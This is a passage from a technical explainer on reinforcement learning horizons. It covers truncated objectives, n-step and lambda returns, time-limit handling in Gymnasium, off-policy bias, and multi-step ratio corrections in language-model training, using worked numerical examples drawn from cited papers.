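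The penalty task that Nidadala and Guthi use to show how truncation fails also seems to satisfy the definition of H-sufficiency as the formula stands, although they list it as a violation. Segments include the actions, so a policy can match the always-patient policy on every segment only by being patient throughout, and it then has the same true return. Even with enough information, a learner that maximises J_h can choose the wrong policy.

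Their condition of *objective consistency* does exclude the penalty task. It requires policies to rank in the same order by truncated return as by true return. This is stricter than a designer needs, since it does no harm if two bad policies swap places in the ranking. But even the weaker requirement that the same policy ranks first depends on true returns. Nidadala and Guthi recommend developing tests to detect such failures, but do not supply one.

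One test is to lengthen the window and see whether the choice changes. A change shows that the shorter window was unreliable, but an unchanged choice is only weak evidence that the window was long enough. In the five-decision task, every window from one to five rewards leads to the same wrong first action.

Knowledge about the task is more useful. A cap on rewards lets a designer apply the test for first actions described above. In the undiscounted five-decision task with a three-reward window, the quick action leads by 1 point and later rewards could differ by up to 120, so the quick action correctly does not pass. A designer may also know that every plan passes through the same state within the window. For example, a delivery robot might start each morning at the same charger, fully charged and with a new set of parcels. Nothing it did the day before can then affect its later rewards, so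 planning only as far as the charger loses nothing.

### How often shallow lookahead is enough

In *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) measured how far ahead an agent has to look in tasks that researchers commonly use to test learning programs. They listed every reachable state and what each action did there, so that they could calculate the optimal policy exactly. Their dataset, BRIDGE, contains 155 tasks: 67 from Atari games, 55 from a set of computer-generated games called Procgen and 33 from MiniGrid, in which an agent moves around a grid to reach a goal. Some have tens of millions of states. The tasks last between 10 and 200 steps, and an action always has the same result in the same state.

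One of their measures, the *effective planning window*, is the shortest moving window that always leads to an optimal policy when the agent ignores all rewards beyond it. It is therefore the shortest horizon that is safe to use in a truncated objective.

Their main measure, the *effective horizon*, allows the agent to learn something about later rewards. A simple algorithm tries every possible sequence of k actions. After each sequence, it plays at random to the end of the task, repeats this m times and averages the total rewards. It then takes the first action of the best sequence and starts again from the next state. With A actions to choose from, the number of steps this takes is

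T² × A^k × m

The effective horizon is the smallest value of k + log_A(m) for which the search has at least an even chance of finding an optimal policy. It measures the difficulty of the search, not a number of rewards.

In about two-thirds of the tasks (104 of 155), k = 1 was enough. An agent with accurate averages could act optimally in these tasks by choosing the action with the best average result if it played at random from then on. PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, found an optimal policy within five million steps in 80 of these 104 tasks, but in only 15 of the other 51.

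These figures overstate how often shallow lookahead is enough. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that k = 1 is always enough when the only reward is for reaching a goal, because random play has some chance of success after a good first action and none after a bad one. All 33 MiniGrid tasks are of this kind. Of the other 122 tasks, k = 1 is enough for 71, or 58%.

More importantly, random play continues to the end of the task, so even with k = 1 the agent counts late rewards. An agent that ignores them often has to look much further ahead:

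| Task | Length in steps | Smallest k | Effective horizon, at most | Effective planning window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGrid, small empty room | 100 | 1 | 1.6 | 5 |
| Freeway (Atari) | 50 | 1 | 8.1 | 44 |
| Montezuma's Revenge (Atari) | 15 | 1 | 8.2 | 15 |
| Maze, exploration level (Procgen) | 100 | 1 | 40.3 | 76 |
| Pong (Atari) | 100 | 42 | 70.1 | 25 |
| Breakout (Atari) | 200 | 105 | 114.9 | 108 |

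In Freeway, one step of lookahead followed by random play is enough, but a truncated objective must include 44 of the 50 rewards. Across BRIDGE, the effective horizon was smaller than the effective planning window in 82% of tasks. It also correctly predicted PPO's success or failure in 86% of tasks, compared with 75% for the planning window. Pong is an exception, perhaps because random play misses balls that a good player would return, and so poorly estimates a position's value.

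The five-decision task shows why random play can help. After a patient first action, an agent that chooses at random has a 1 in 16 chance of staying patient and avoiding the penalty. Its average return is −16.75, which is better than the −17 it averages after a quick first action. But single attempts vary by several points, so it would take about 1,300 attempts with each action to distinguish a difference of 0.25 clearly from chance. Looking one step ahead is therefore enough here only for an agent that can run many full-length trials, and a short horizon is often used to avoid such trials.

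Laidlaw and colleagues also cut most of the games in BRIDGE short to keep the number of states manageable, and they included many Atari games several times at different lengths. The results therefore show how far ahead an agent must look within a task that is already short. In Skiing, the cutoff would have changed which behaviour the rewards encouraged, so they let the game run for another 200 frames after the agent's last action. Even then, the effective planning window covered all 10 steps.

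*The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) later repeated the test with some randomness. At every step, each BRIDGE task had a 25% chance of repeating the previous action instead of the chosen one. In more than half of the tasks, k = 1 was still enough to get at least 95% of the way from the worst possible return to the best. This is a looser standard than exact optimality, so the figure is not directly comparable with the earlier two-thirds.

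They also built a learning algorithm, SQIRL, that explores at random and looks at most five steps ahead, using a neural network to estimate the results of random play. It solved 69 of the 155 tasks, compared with 96 for PPO and 76 for DQN, another standard algorithm. It scored higher than both in three of six full-length Atari games and lower than both in two. Looking only a few steps ahead can therefore work in long games too, at least when the learner estimates what happens after those steps. Full-length games have too many states to list, so nobody has measured how far ahead an agent would need to look if it ignored later rewards.

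## Do value targets that look a few steps ahead have the same fault?

An n-step return keeps the true objective, however small n is, if its estimate of the later rewards is exact. It has the same fault as the truncated objective if the estimate is badly wrong, the state leaves out something the estimate depends on, or the software sets the estimate to zero.

### The five decisions again, with an estimate

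Take n = 1, the shortest possible target, in the five-decision task, where a single quick action is enough to bring the penalty of 20 points. After a quick first action, the best the agent can do is to take four more, which brings 4 − 20 = −16. After a patient first action, it can stay patient and get 0. The two targets are

quick: 1 + (4 − 20) = −15

patient: 0 + 0 = 0

An agent that counted only one reward would compare 1 with 0 and choose the quick action. The one-step targets also use one reward, but they add an estimate that includes the penalty, which reverses the choice. A larger n gives the same totals. With n = 3, three quick actions and the estimate after them come to 3 + (2 − 20) = −15. PPO judges an action by how much better it is than average. *An Approximate Ascent Approach To Prove Convergence of PPO* (2026) similarly reports that cutting this calculation off at the end of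 a recorded stretch adds no bias if the value function is exact.

But a learner has to build up the estimate first. Suppose all its estimates start at zero, and on each pass it updates every state once with a one-step target that assumes the best next action. After n passes, the estimated value of the starting state is the best total over the first n rewards. The penalty doesn't affect the estimates for the first decision until the sixth pass, so a learner that stops after five still prefers the quick action, by 5 points to 4, as if it had counted only five rewards. A short target doesn't change which policy is best, but stopping training too early can have the same effect as a short horizon.

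### What the proof covers, and what it leaves open

Nidadala and Guthi list n-step returns as a form of horizon reduction, but their Proposition 2 is about a learner that uses "purely truncated returns", with no access to later rewards and no estimate of them. The proof therefore doesn't apply to an n-step return that includes an accurate estimate of later rewards.

Their concern is still partly justified, because the estimate usually comes from the same limited records as everything else. Suppose every record of the five-decision task stops just before the final reward, and the learner treats the end of the record as the end of the task. It will then estimate that 4 more points follow either first action. The targets are 5 for quick and 4 for patient, so the learner makes the same mistake as before.

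An estimate can also be accurate for the wrong policy. If the recorded agents nearly always took quick actions, then a patient first action was nearly always followed by quick ones, for a total of 4 − 20 = −16. A quick first action led to a total of −15. Both totals are correct for the recorded behaviour, but they favour the quick action. To find the better policy, the learner needs an estimate of the total when an agent stays patient throughout, and the records may contain no example of this.

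Even with good records, small errors can add up over a long task. *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning* (Xu, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) shows this for a fixed policy in a task without chance. The error in a state's estimated value is exactly the sum of the one-step mismatches from that state to the end, where a mismatch is the difference between an estimate and its one-step target. If each of 1,000 estimates is 0.01 points above its target, the first is 10 points too high. The average squared training error is only 0.0001, so a low training error doesn't guarantee a good estimate. If the mismatches were randomly positive or negative, they would mostly cancel, and the typical error would be about 0.3 points.

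When options are closer in value, a smaller error can change which one is chosen. In the five-decision task, the estimate after a quick action would have to be more than 15 points too high to reverse the first choice, but many real choices are much closer than that.

### When the state leaves out the early choice

So far, the state has included whether the agent has ever taken a quick action. Suppose it now includes only how many decisions remain. Both first actions then lead to what looks like the same state, with the same estimate V. The one-step targets are 1 + V for quick and 0 + V for patient, so the target for quick is 1 point higher whatever V is. More data would make V more accurate but wouldn't change that difference.

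Any n up to 5 leads to the same mistake at the first decision, because the sampled rewards stop before the penalty and the value estimate added to them is the same for either action. The sample first includes the penalty at n = 6. The table compares the two extremes for an agent that chooses at random after its first action.

| Target | Quick first | Patient first | Better first action |
|---|---|---|---|
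| One reward plus an estimate | −16.38 | −17.38 | quick |
| All six rewards | −17.00 | −16.75 | patient |

The one-step estimate averages over all attempts, and 31 in 32 of them end in the penalty. It therefore undervalues the patient action, because it includes penalties caused by quick actions in other attempts. It also slightly overvalues the quick action.

*Mitigating Partial Observability in Sequential Decision Processes via the Lambda Discrepancy* (Allen, Kirtland and colleagues, 2024) turns this kind of disagreement into a test. One of its examples is a T-shaped maze. The agent starts on a blue or red square, whose colour tells it which way the reward lies, then walks down a corridor where every square looks alike and has to go up or down at the end. If the agent always goes up, it succeeds every time after a blue start and never after a red one. Full returns show this difference,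 but one-step targets give both starting squares the same value because they rely on the estimated value of the next square, which looks the same after either start.

Allen and colleagues prove that, if the state contains everything relevant about the past, short and long targets lead to the same values. If it doesn't, the values almost always differ, at least in a broad class of tasks. A gap is therefore a sign that relevant information is missing from the state, although the absence of a gap doesn't quite prove that the state is complete. They also trained agents with memory to reduce this gap. On a set of difficult tasks with hidden information, these agents often did significantly better than agents trained without this extra aim, and never worse.

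The remedy is different from the one for a truncated objective. Counting more rewards can help, but even n = 1 is enough if the state includes one extra bit that records whether the agent has been quick.

### Training time limits

Engineers often stop a training attempt after a fixed number of steps and start another, so that the learner encounters a wider range of situations. For instance, a walking robot may train in stretches of a few hundred steps, although it should be able to walk all day. At the end of each stretch, the program must assign a value to the last state. If it treats the time limit as the end of the task, it sets that value to zero, and the target leaves out all later rewards.

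Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two kinds of time limit. If the limit is part of the task, as in a game that lasts five minutes, the value after it is zero, but the state must include the time remaining. If the limit exists only for training, the learner should add its value estimate for the last state, as it would at any other step. They call this partial-episode bootstrapping.

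One experiment compared three learners in a small grid with a goal worth 50 points in one corner and a goal worth 20 in the opposite one. Each move subtracted 1 point, and each attempt ended after three steps. The standard learner treated the limit as the end of the task, without seeing the time remaining. It always headed for the nearer goal, even when it couldn't get there in time. The learner with the time remaining included in its state went for a goal only if it could reach one, and otherwise stayed put. The learner that used partial-episode bootstrapping always headed for the larger goal, which is the best policy without a time limit.

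The standard learner's mistake has much the same effect as heavier discounting. Away from the goals, one move in three was the last of its attempt, and the learner counted nothing after it. On average, it therefore multiplied the value of the next square by 0.66, which is two-thirds of the 0.99 discount factor. From four moves away, the larger goal would be worth about 12 points to this learner, less than the 19 it gives to an adjacent small goal. With a factor of 0.99, the larger goal would be worth about 45.

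Another of their experiments used Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that earns reward for moving forward. When the task lasted 300 steps and the program was given the time remaining, the robot learned to throw itself forward just before the end. This gained distance within the 300 steps, but the robot then fell over. With partial-episode bootstrapping, a robot trained in stretches of only 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours. In a third task, a ball had to push a cube to one target after another. Training attempts lasted 50 steps, usually enough for one target, and tests lasted 1,000. The learner with bootstrapping reached far more targets than the standard one.

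Pardo and colleagues note that the correction needs a reliable estimate at the cutoff, so the learner must have experience of what comes later. If every attempt starts in the same place and stops after 50 steps, the learner may never see the states that matter. They recommend varying the starting states widely.

The correction may not be worth making when the step limit is long. Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues tested it on five simulated-robot tasks in *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2020), a study of more than 250,000 trained agents. They found no visible effect, which they attributed to the limit of 1,000 steps. That seems plausible, because with gamma at 0.99 a reward 1,000 steps away counts for less than 0.005% of its value, so the error matters only near the end of an attempt. But they scored agents by their return per attempt, presumably under the same limit,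 so a robot that would have fallen at step 1,001 would not have scored any lower for it.

### How software marks the end of an attempt

For years, many programs made this mistake because Gym, a popular library of test tasks for reinforcement learning, gave the same "done" signal whether the robot had fallen over or the time had run out. A separate field recorded the reason, but many programmers didn't know about it. According to Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API*, only one of the top four Google results for a DQN tutorial handled the difference correctly in July 2022.

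Version 0.26 of Gym and its successor, Gymnasium, replaced "done" with two signals. "Terminated" means that the task itself has ended, which includes reaching a time limit that belongs to the task. "Truncated" means that something outside the task stopped the attempt. (The word is a little confusing here, since a "truncated" attempt is one whose target should still include later rewards.) The developers also considered a design that would have let old programs run unchanged, but rejected it because programmers would then have had no reason to fix them. The correct one-step target is now

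reward + gamma × (1 − terminated) × value of the next state

where "terminated" is 1 if the task has ended and 0 otherwise. Older programs often had "done" in its place.

Besides the right signal, the program needs the right next state. Simulators often reset the robot as soon as an attempt ends, so the next state they report may be the start of a new attempt. Sabatini, Li and Hutter (2026), in *Bridging the Gap*, changed their simulator to save the state just before the reset. Their learner reuses old experience many times, so they store this state instead of its estimated value, which would soon be out of date. Together with other changes, including five-step returns, this brought their algorithm, SAC, up to the level of PPO on seven different legged robots. They didn't test the time-limit correction separately, so its share of the improvement is unknown.

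Early in training there may be no value estimate worth adding. Kernbach, Elsheikh and colleagues (2026), in *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization*, wanted to pretrain a value network using only sampled rewards, so they let each attempt run past its normal limit until discounting made the remaining rewards negligible. After h extra steps, the remaining discounted rewards total at most Rγ^h/(1 − γ), where R is the maximum reward per step. With γ = 0.99, R = 1 and a tolerated error of 1 point, h is 459. Across 15 simulated robot tasks, running longer attempts reduced the total number of steps needed to reach a target score by 10.4%. The method depends on discounting, because the missing rewards have no upper limit when γ is 1.

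### Predicting a truncated return on purpose

In the time-limit case, a zero at the end is usually an accident. De Asis, Chan and colleagues (2019), in *Fixed-Horizon Temporal Difference Methods for Stable Reinforcement Learning*, put it there deliberately. Temporal-difference learning is the general name for adjusting an estimate towards a target that contains another estimate. Their version keeps a separate value function for each horizon, and each one uses the next shorter one in its target:

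target for V_h(s(t)) = r(t) + γ V_(h−1)(s(t + 1)),  with V_0 = 0

V_1 predicts the next reward, V_2 predicts the next two, and so on up to the longest horizon. An agent that acts on the value function with the longest horizon still ignores rewards beyond it, so it runs the same risk of choosing a dominated policy.

The benefit of fixed horizons is stability. In ordinary temporal-difference learning, a value function appears in its own target. With a neural network, raising the estimate for one state can also raise the estimate for the next, which raises the target again. If the data come from a different policy, they may not visit the states that would correct the error, and the estimates can grow without limit. Researchers call this combination of bootstrapping, approximation and data from another policy the deadly triad. Fixed horizons remove the loop. V_0 is zero from the start, so V_1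 has a fixed target. Once V_1 settles, V_2 has a stable target too, and so on for longer horizons.

De Asis and colleagues tested this on Baird's counterexample, a seven-state task designed to show that ordinary temporal-difference learning can diverge. All rewards are zero, so the correct values are also zero. In 1,000 runs with horizons up to 100, the fixed-horizon estimates swung widely at first but consistently settled at zero. The proof of convergence with neural networks needs stronger assumptions, including that the network can always fit its current target closely.

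They also used the method to choose actions. In one maze, each step scored −1, the shortest way out took 14 steps, and a random move replaced the agent's choice 75% of the time. A horizon of 8 worked badly because every action at the start scored −8. A horizon of 16 did considerably better than 32 or 48, even though the best policy needs about 62 steps on average. A horizon of 16 is just long enough to cover the shortest path, and it leaves out much of the noise.

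In Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft-landing task, a fixed-horizon network with horizons of up to 64 steps learned more steadily than DQN. It was also much less sensitive to the discount factor, whereas DQN diverged immediately without discounting. Stability may not be the only reason for the better result. De Asis and colleagues suggest that having to predict 64 quantities instead of one may have helped the network learn useful features.

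Keeping many value functions also takes more computation, up to one update per horizon at every step. When the learner is only predicting the return of a fixed policy, n-step targets can reduce this. With a longest horizon of 100 and n = 10, it needs only the horizons 10, 20, 30 and so on, and about 19 operations per step instead of 100. This saving is harder to get when the learner chooses actions, because the best action can differ between horizons and the learner has to find it for each one.

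Having a separate value for each horizon also shows when a reward arrives. Without discounting, V_6 minus V_5 is the expected sixth reward. For the always-quick policy in the five-decision task, V_6 is −15 and V_5 is 5, so the expected sixth reward is −20, which is the whole delayed penalty.

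## How do bias and variance change with the number of steps?

An n-step target with a larger n uses more sampled rewards and gives less weight to the learner's own estimate, which usually reduces bias but increases variance. The best n depends on how accurate the estimate already is and on whether the sampled actions come from the policy the learner is evaluating.

### When the policy collects its own data

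Suppose the actions do come from that policy. With discounting, the n-step return becomes

r(t) + γ r(t + 1) + … + γ^(n−1) r(t + n − 1) + γ^n V(s(t + n))

The sampled rewards are correct on average, so any bias comes from V. If V is off by e points in every state, the target is off by γ^n × e on average. If each reward also varies by chance, independently of the others and with variance v, this noise adds

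v × (1 + γ² + … + γ^(2(n−1))) = v(1 − γ^(2n))/(1 − γ²)

to the expected squared error. The table shows the result for γ = 0.9 and v = 1.

| Target | Squared error from noise | Total if V is off by 4 | Total if V is off by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| n = 1 | 1.00 | 13.96 | 1.81 |
| n = 5 | 3.43 | 9.01 | 3.78 |
| All rewards | 5.26 | 5.26 | 5.26 |

In this simple model, the best target is always either the shortest or the longest. A single full return has a squared error of v/(1 − γ²), or 5.26. If the squared error of V is larger than that, each additional sampled reward reduces the target's error; if it is smaller, each one increases it. Long targets therefore work better early in training, when V is inaccurate, and short targets work better later.

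Without discounting, γ^n stays at 1, so a constant error in V adds the same bias to the target until the sample reaches the end of the task. Before that point, a longer target reduces bias only if V is more accurate for later states. It often is, because less of the task remains to predict.

### The Kearns and Singh bound

Researchers had long described this trade-off informally. Kearns and Singh (2000), in *"Bias-Variance" Error Bounds for Temporal Difference Updates*, gave the first rigorous upper bounds. Their learner works in rounds. In each round it collects m trajectories from every state, averages their n-step targets and updates all its estimates at once. (They write k for the number of steps and n for the number of trajectories.) If rewards lie between −1 and 1, then with probability at least 1 − δ the largest error in any state's value satisfies

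new error ≤ (1 − γ^n)/(1 − γ) × √(3 log(n/δ)/m) + γ^n × old error

The first term covers the noise. The square root is a margin that, with the stated probability, none of the n average rewards exceeds, and the fraction in front of it adds up the discounted margins. The second term is the error in V, which enters the target multiplied by γ^n. If the error starts at 1 and the inequality holds in every round, then after p rounds

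error ≤ (1 − γ^(np))/(1 − γ) × √(3 log(n/δ)/m) + γ^(np)

With the settings from Kearns and Singh's plots (γ = 0.9, δ = 0.1 and m = 3,000), the bound gives these values:

| Steps in the target | After 1 round | After 5 rounds | After 40 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| n = 1 | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.49 |
| n = 5 | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| n = 25 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

A larger n reduces the bound faster but leaves it at a higher final level. This suggests starting with a large n and lowering it as the estimates improve. Kearns and Singh calculate such a schedule by choosing, in each round, the n that lowers the bound most. Collecting more trajectories per round favours a larger n for a given old error, because the noise term shrinks in proportion to 1/√m.

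They tested the idea on a ring of five states, where the learner moved to the next state with probability 0.95 and otherwise stayed put. Two neighbouring states gave rewards of 1 and −1, and the others gave none. With larger values of n, the error again fell faster but levelled off at a higher level. A schedule that decreased n over time did better than any of the fixed values from 1 to 100. But they derived that schedule from the measured error curves, which they could calculate only because they knew the true values.

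The bound is a weak argument against long targets. The whole predicted disadvantage comes from the n in the logarithm under the square root, since without it the final level would be the same for every n. That n is there because the proof requires all n average rewards to be accurate at once. Pan and Schölkopf (2026), in *On the Variance of Temporal Difference Learning and its Reduction*, also note that the bound grows without limit as n increases, although the return itself is limited. The bound also omits the randomness in which states the trajectories reach and the noise left in V from earlier rounds.

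Pan and Schölkopf prove that, after many rounds, n-step estimates vary no more than averages of the same number of full returns, whatever n is, but they may not vary any less. In one experiment, the learner moved around a loop of eight states and received 0.25 or −0.25 at each step, depending on a random action. With n at 4, 16 or 64, the error settled at the same level as with full returns. All eight trajectories from a given state reached the same later state, so the learner was averaging eight copies of one estimate.

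With an added 25% chance of staying in place at each step, trajectories from one state now ended in several different states, and the estimates for those states came from different samples. The extra randomness made the learner's estimates less noisy, and shorter targets now ended with a lower error. The advantage of a short target therefore comes partly from combining the experience of many trajectories, which a single long return can't do.

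They also compare targets that use the same amount of data, such as ten rounds with n = 1 and one round with n = 10. Starting from the same estimates, both give the same result on average, and the ten short rounds never have higher variance than the long one. These results assume that the learner samples states evenly or independently, which a program that learns as it moves through a task rarely does.

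### Averaging returns of different lengths

A learner can use the *lambda-return*, a weighted average of n-step returns of every length, instead of choosing one n. The n-step return gets a weight of (1 − λ)λ^(n−1), where λ (lambda) is between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.5, the one-step return gets half the weight, the two-step return gets a quarter, and so on. At λ = 0 only the one-step return counts, and at λ = 1 only the full return does.

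The average has a simpler form in terms of the *temporal-difference error*, or TD error, which is the one-step target minus the current estimate:

d(t) = r(t) + γV(s(t + 1)) − V(s(t))

Adding up n of these errors, each discounted for its delay, gives the n-step return minus V(s(t)), because all the values in between cancel. The error d(t + i) appears in every return longer than i steps, and the weights of those returns add up to λ^i. The lambda-return is therefore

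V(s(t)) + d(t) + γλ d(t + 1) + (γλ)² d(t + 2) + …

*High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) uses the same sum without its first term to estimate an action's *advantage* over the policy's average behaviour. PPO commonly uses this method. In the paper's tests on simulated robots, λ between 0.9 and 0.99 usually worked best, and λ = 0 introduced too much bias.

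Averaging these returns can reduce variance, even though they all come from one trajectory, because it gives the later TD errors less weight. Compare a two-step return with an equal mix of a one-step and a three-step return, without discounting. Both have an average length of two steps. If the TD errors are uncorrelated and each has variance κ, the two-step return has a variance of 2κ. The mix gives its three TD errors weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/2, so its variance is (1 + 1/4 + 1/4)κ, or 1.5κ. If the errors are perfectly correlated, both have a variance of 4κ.

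Daley, White and Machado (2024) prove this in general in *Averaging n-step Returns Reduces Variance in Reinforcement Learning*. They call any weighted average of two or more n-step returns a *compound return*, and compare it with the single n-step return that guarantees the same reduction in the worst error of V. The two match when the weighted average of γ, γ², γ³ and so on equals γ^n or, without discounting, when the weighted average length equals n. The compound return then has strictly lower variance, provided the TD errors are not perfectly correlated. For a lambda-return without discounting, the matching value is λ = (n − 1)/n, so λ = 0.9 corresponds to n = 10. With uncorrelated errors, this lambda-return has a variance of about 5.3κ, compared with 10κ for the 10-step return.

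The proof assumes that all TD errors have the same variance and that every pair of them has the same correlation. Real tasks rarely meet these assumptions exactly. In three small tasks that didn't, the measured variance of n-step returns stayed within the model's limits and grew roughly in proportion to n, as it would with weakly correlated errors. The theorem also equates only the worst-case biases of the two returns, so their actual biases can differ.

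Daley and colleagues first tested the result on a 19-state random walk, with n set to 2, 3, 5 and 10. With small updates, n-step returns and the matching lambda-returns learned at nearly the same rate, because the noise averages out over many updates. With large updates, the error of the n-step returns rose much more sharply than that of the lambda-returns. The lambda-return had the lower error at its best setting in all four pairs.

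Lambda-returns take a lot of computation in a program such as DQN, which learns from randomly chosen stretches of old experience and would need a separate value estimate for every length. Daley and colleagues therefore averaged only two returns. To match n = 3, for example, they gave a one-step return a weight of 0.594 and a six-step return a weight of 0.406. Across five simple video games, the averaged return did significantly better than the n-step return in one game at n = 3 and in three games at n = 5, with no significant difference in the others. In PPO, full lambda-returns did better in seven of nine comparisons on simulated robots. The researchers acknowledge that lower variance may not be the only reason for these improvements.

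### Recorded data from another policy

An n-step target follows the actions in the data, so if a policy other than the one being evaluated chose them, the target partly measures that other policy. In the five-decision task, suppose a learner is evaluating the always-patient policy, whose true value is 0, using a recorded attempt that starts with two patient actions and then a quick one. The three-step target from the start is 1 − 20 = −19, which includes the penalty for the quick action. The one-step target is correctly 0 because it uses the patient policy's value after the first action.

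One-step targets avoid this bias when the learner estimates the value of a state and an action together, because the recorded action is then the one being evaluated and V covers everything after it. *Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2026) makes this point about programs that reuse their own past experience. Their multi-step targets become more biased as the stored data get older, because the policy has changed since the data were recorded.

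Xu and colleagues, whose result on accumulating one-step errors came up earlier, derive an approximate formula for the combined effect. Take a task of T steps without discounting and cut it into T/n blocks of n steps. At the start of each block,

estimate − true value = mismatch + n − 1 advantages + error at the start of the next block

The mismatch is the difference between the estimate and its n-step target. An advantage here is the value of a recorded action minus the value of what the evaluated policy would have done, so it is negative when the recorded action is worse. There are only n − 1 advantages because the learner is estimating the value of the first action in the block.

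Adding up the blocks gives T/n mismatches and (1 − 1/n)T advantages. If the mismatches are random, their variances add. If the evaluated policy is close to optimal, the advantages are all zero or negative, so they accumulate instead of cancelling. The expected squared error at the start is then about

(T/n)L + (1 − 1/n)²T²A²

where L is the training loss (the average squared mismatch) and A is the average advantage of the recorded actions that the targets follow.

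The formula assumes that actions have fully predictable results and that the value at the end of the task is known exactly. It also assumes that the mismatches are noise that averages zero over repeated training runs, has the same variance throughout and is only weakly correlated from block to block. It leaves out interaction between the noise and the bias. The mismatches may not average zero if, for example, all rewards are negative and training pulls every estimate slightly towards zero. They then have the same sign and add up much faster. Discounting limits the build-up to roughly the last 1/(1 − γ) steps.

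With T = 1,000 and L held at 0.01, the formula gives these squared errors:

| Steps in the target | A = −0.001 | A = −0.0025 | A = −0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| n = 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| n = 2 | 5.25 | 6.56 | 30 |
| n = 5 | 2.64 | 6.00 | 66 |
| n = 20 | 1.40 | 6.14 | 90.75 |
| n = 1,000 | 1.01 | 6.25 | 99.81 |

When A is −0.0025 points per step, the best n is 5, where noise contributes 2 and bias contributes 4. A very large n raises the total only to 6.25, so the exact choice hardly matters. When A is −0.01, the best n is 1, and choosing 5 makes the squared error more than six times as large. When A is −0.001, n should be as large as possible. A tenfold difference in the average quality of the recorded actions therefore moves the best n from one extreme to the other.

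Setting the derivative with respect to 1/n to zero gives the best value:

n = 1/(1 − L/(2TA²))

This applies if L is smaller than 2TA². Otherwise, n should be as large as possible. Longer tasks favour a smaller n, because the squared bias grows with T² and the noise only with T. At A = −0.0025, doubling the task to 2,000 steps lowers the best whole-number n from 5 to 2, and halving it to 500 steps makes the longest possible target best. Even slightly worse recorded actions can do the most damage in long tasks, where designers often turn to multi-step targets because of the length. The example holds L constant, but in practice the training loss would probably change with n.

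Xu and colleagues tested both effects on a chain of 512 to 4,096 states. The right action moves the learner one state forward, the wrong one sends it back to the start, and each step loses 1 point. When all the recorded actions after the first were right, 64-step targets stayed accurate, while the error of one-step targets grew about a thousandfold from the shortest chain to the longest. When one in 500 of those actions was wrong, the 64-step estimates failed badly. A wrong action at the 2,000th state loses about 2,000 points, so the average advantage there is about −4 even at that rate.

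This supports the direction of both effects but not the predicted size of the first. The longest chain is eight times as long as the shortest, so under the noise assumption its error should be only about 2.8 times as large. Even if all the mismatches had the same sign, it would be only eight times as large. The observed increase was larger, so the mismatches themselves must have grown, perhaps because every network was trained for the same one million updates.

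One way to keep a large n is *importance sampling*, which weights each sample by the probability of its actions under the current policy divided by their probability when they were recorded. This removes the bias on average but can add a lot of noise. In a ten-step target, nine recorded actions follow the first. If the current policy is 1.5 times as likely to take each of them, the weight is 1.5⁹, or about 38. In *SACn*, Łyskawa, Lewandowski and Wawrzyński (2025) found that some ratios for a single action were too large for the computer's number format, so they were stored as infinity. They capped the weights at a level that a quarter of each batch exceeded, which made training stable but reintroduced some bias.

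Other methods reduce the influence of poor recorded actions. *Upper-Expectile Multi-Step Q-Learning for Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives more weight to n-step targets with higher values, although in a very random task this could also favour lucky outcomes. Xu and colleagues extend a target only through recorded actions that have high value under the learner's own estimates.

### Correction steps in language-model training

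A similar trade-off arises when language models learn from problems whose answers a program can check. Each token is an action, and the only reward comes at the end of the response. The model writes a batch of responses, and training updates it several times on that batch. After the first update, the responses come from a slightly older policy than the one being trained.

For each token, let ρ be its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. Yoon, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Step Likelihood-Ratio Correction for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, start from an exact formula for the change in expected reward:

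J(new) − J(old) = E[ R × Σ (ρ(t) − 1) × ρ(t + 1) × ρ(t + 2) × … × ρ(T) ]

Here R is the reward for the whole response, the sum runs over its T tokens, and E averages over responses from the old policy. PPO and similar methods leave out the ratios after ρ(t), so they ignore how the update changes the probability of the rest of the response. Yoon and colleagues keep the first N − 1 of those ratios, so N counts probability ratios rather than sampled rewards. Setting N = 1 gives the usual objective, and N = T gives the exact one.

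They prove that, with high probability, the true improvement is at least the estimated improvement minus two terms. If rewards are at most 1, the first is

2(T − N)(T − N + 1)D²

where D is the largest difference between the old and new policies' next-token probabilities, on a scale from 0 to 1. This limits the bias from the missing ratios, and it falls to zero at N = T. The second term limits the noise. It grows roughly like (1 + ε)^(N−1), where ε is the furthest any ratio can be from 1, and shrinks with the square root of the number of responses. In recorded robot data, a longer target adds bias because it follows more actions without correcting for them. Here each additional step is itself a correction, so it removes bias and adds noise.

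In a toy problem with three possible tokens and responses of seven tokens, bias fell and variance rose as N increased, consistent with the theorem. Yoon and colleagues then trained two language models on mathematics problems. Across seven tests, the 1.7-billion-parameter model answered an average of 30.7% of questions correctly, compared with 27.9% for its N = 1 version. The 8-billion-parameter model averaged 51.5%, compared with 50.1%. Of the several values of N compared, 4 worked best, and all those above 1 did better than N = 1.

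The theorem probably doesn't explain that gain. For a response of 1,000 tokens, moving from N = 1 to N = 4 lowers the bias term by only 0.6%, and the training allowed responses of 8,000 tokens or more. The practical method also caps the product of the ratios, which limits the noise. Another observation by Yoon and colleagues seems more relevant. With N = 1, about 20% of neighbouring token pairs received corrections in opposite directions, and the additional ratios reduced this to about 10%.

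### Noise, wrong estimates and a wrong objective

Three errors can lead a learner to a bad policy. It may have too few samples, so that which action looks best depends on chance. Its value estimates may be wrong, or its objective may leave out or underweight something that matters in the task.

In Schulman and colleagues' account, which treats the true task as undiscounted, setting λ below 1 biases the result only if V is inaccurate, while setting γ below 1 biases it however accurate V is. The table illustrates this difference with the five-decision task. It gives the estimated lead of the always-quick policy over the always-patient one, when the true lead is −15.

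| Setting | V is zero everywhere | V is exact |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 1, λ = 0.5 | 1.31 | −15 |
| γ = 0.5, λ = 1 | 1.31 | 1.31 |

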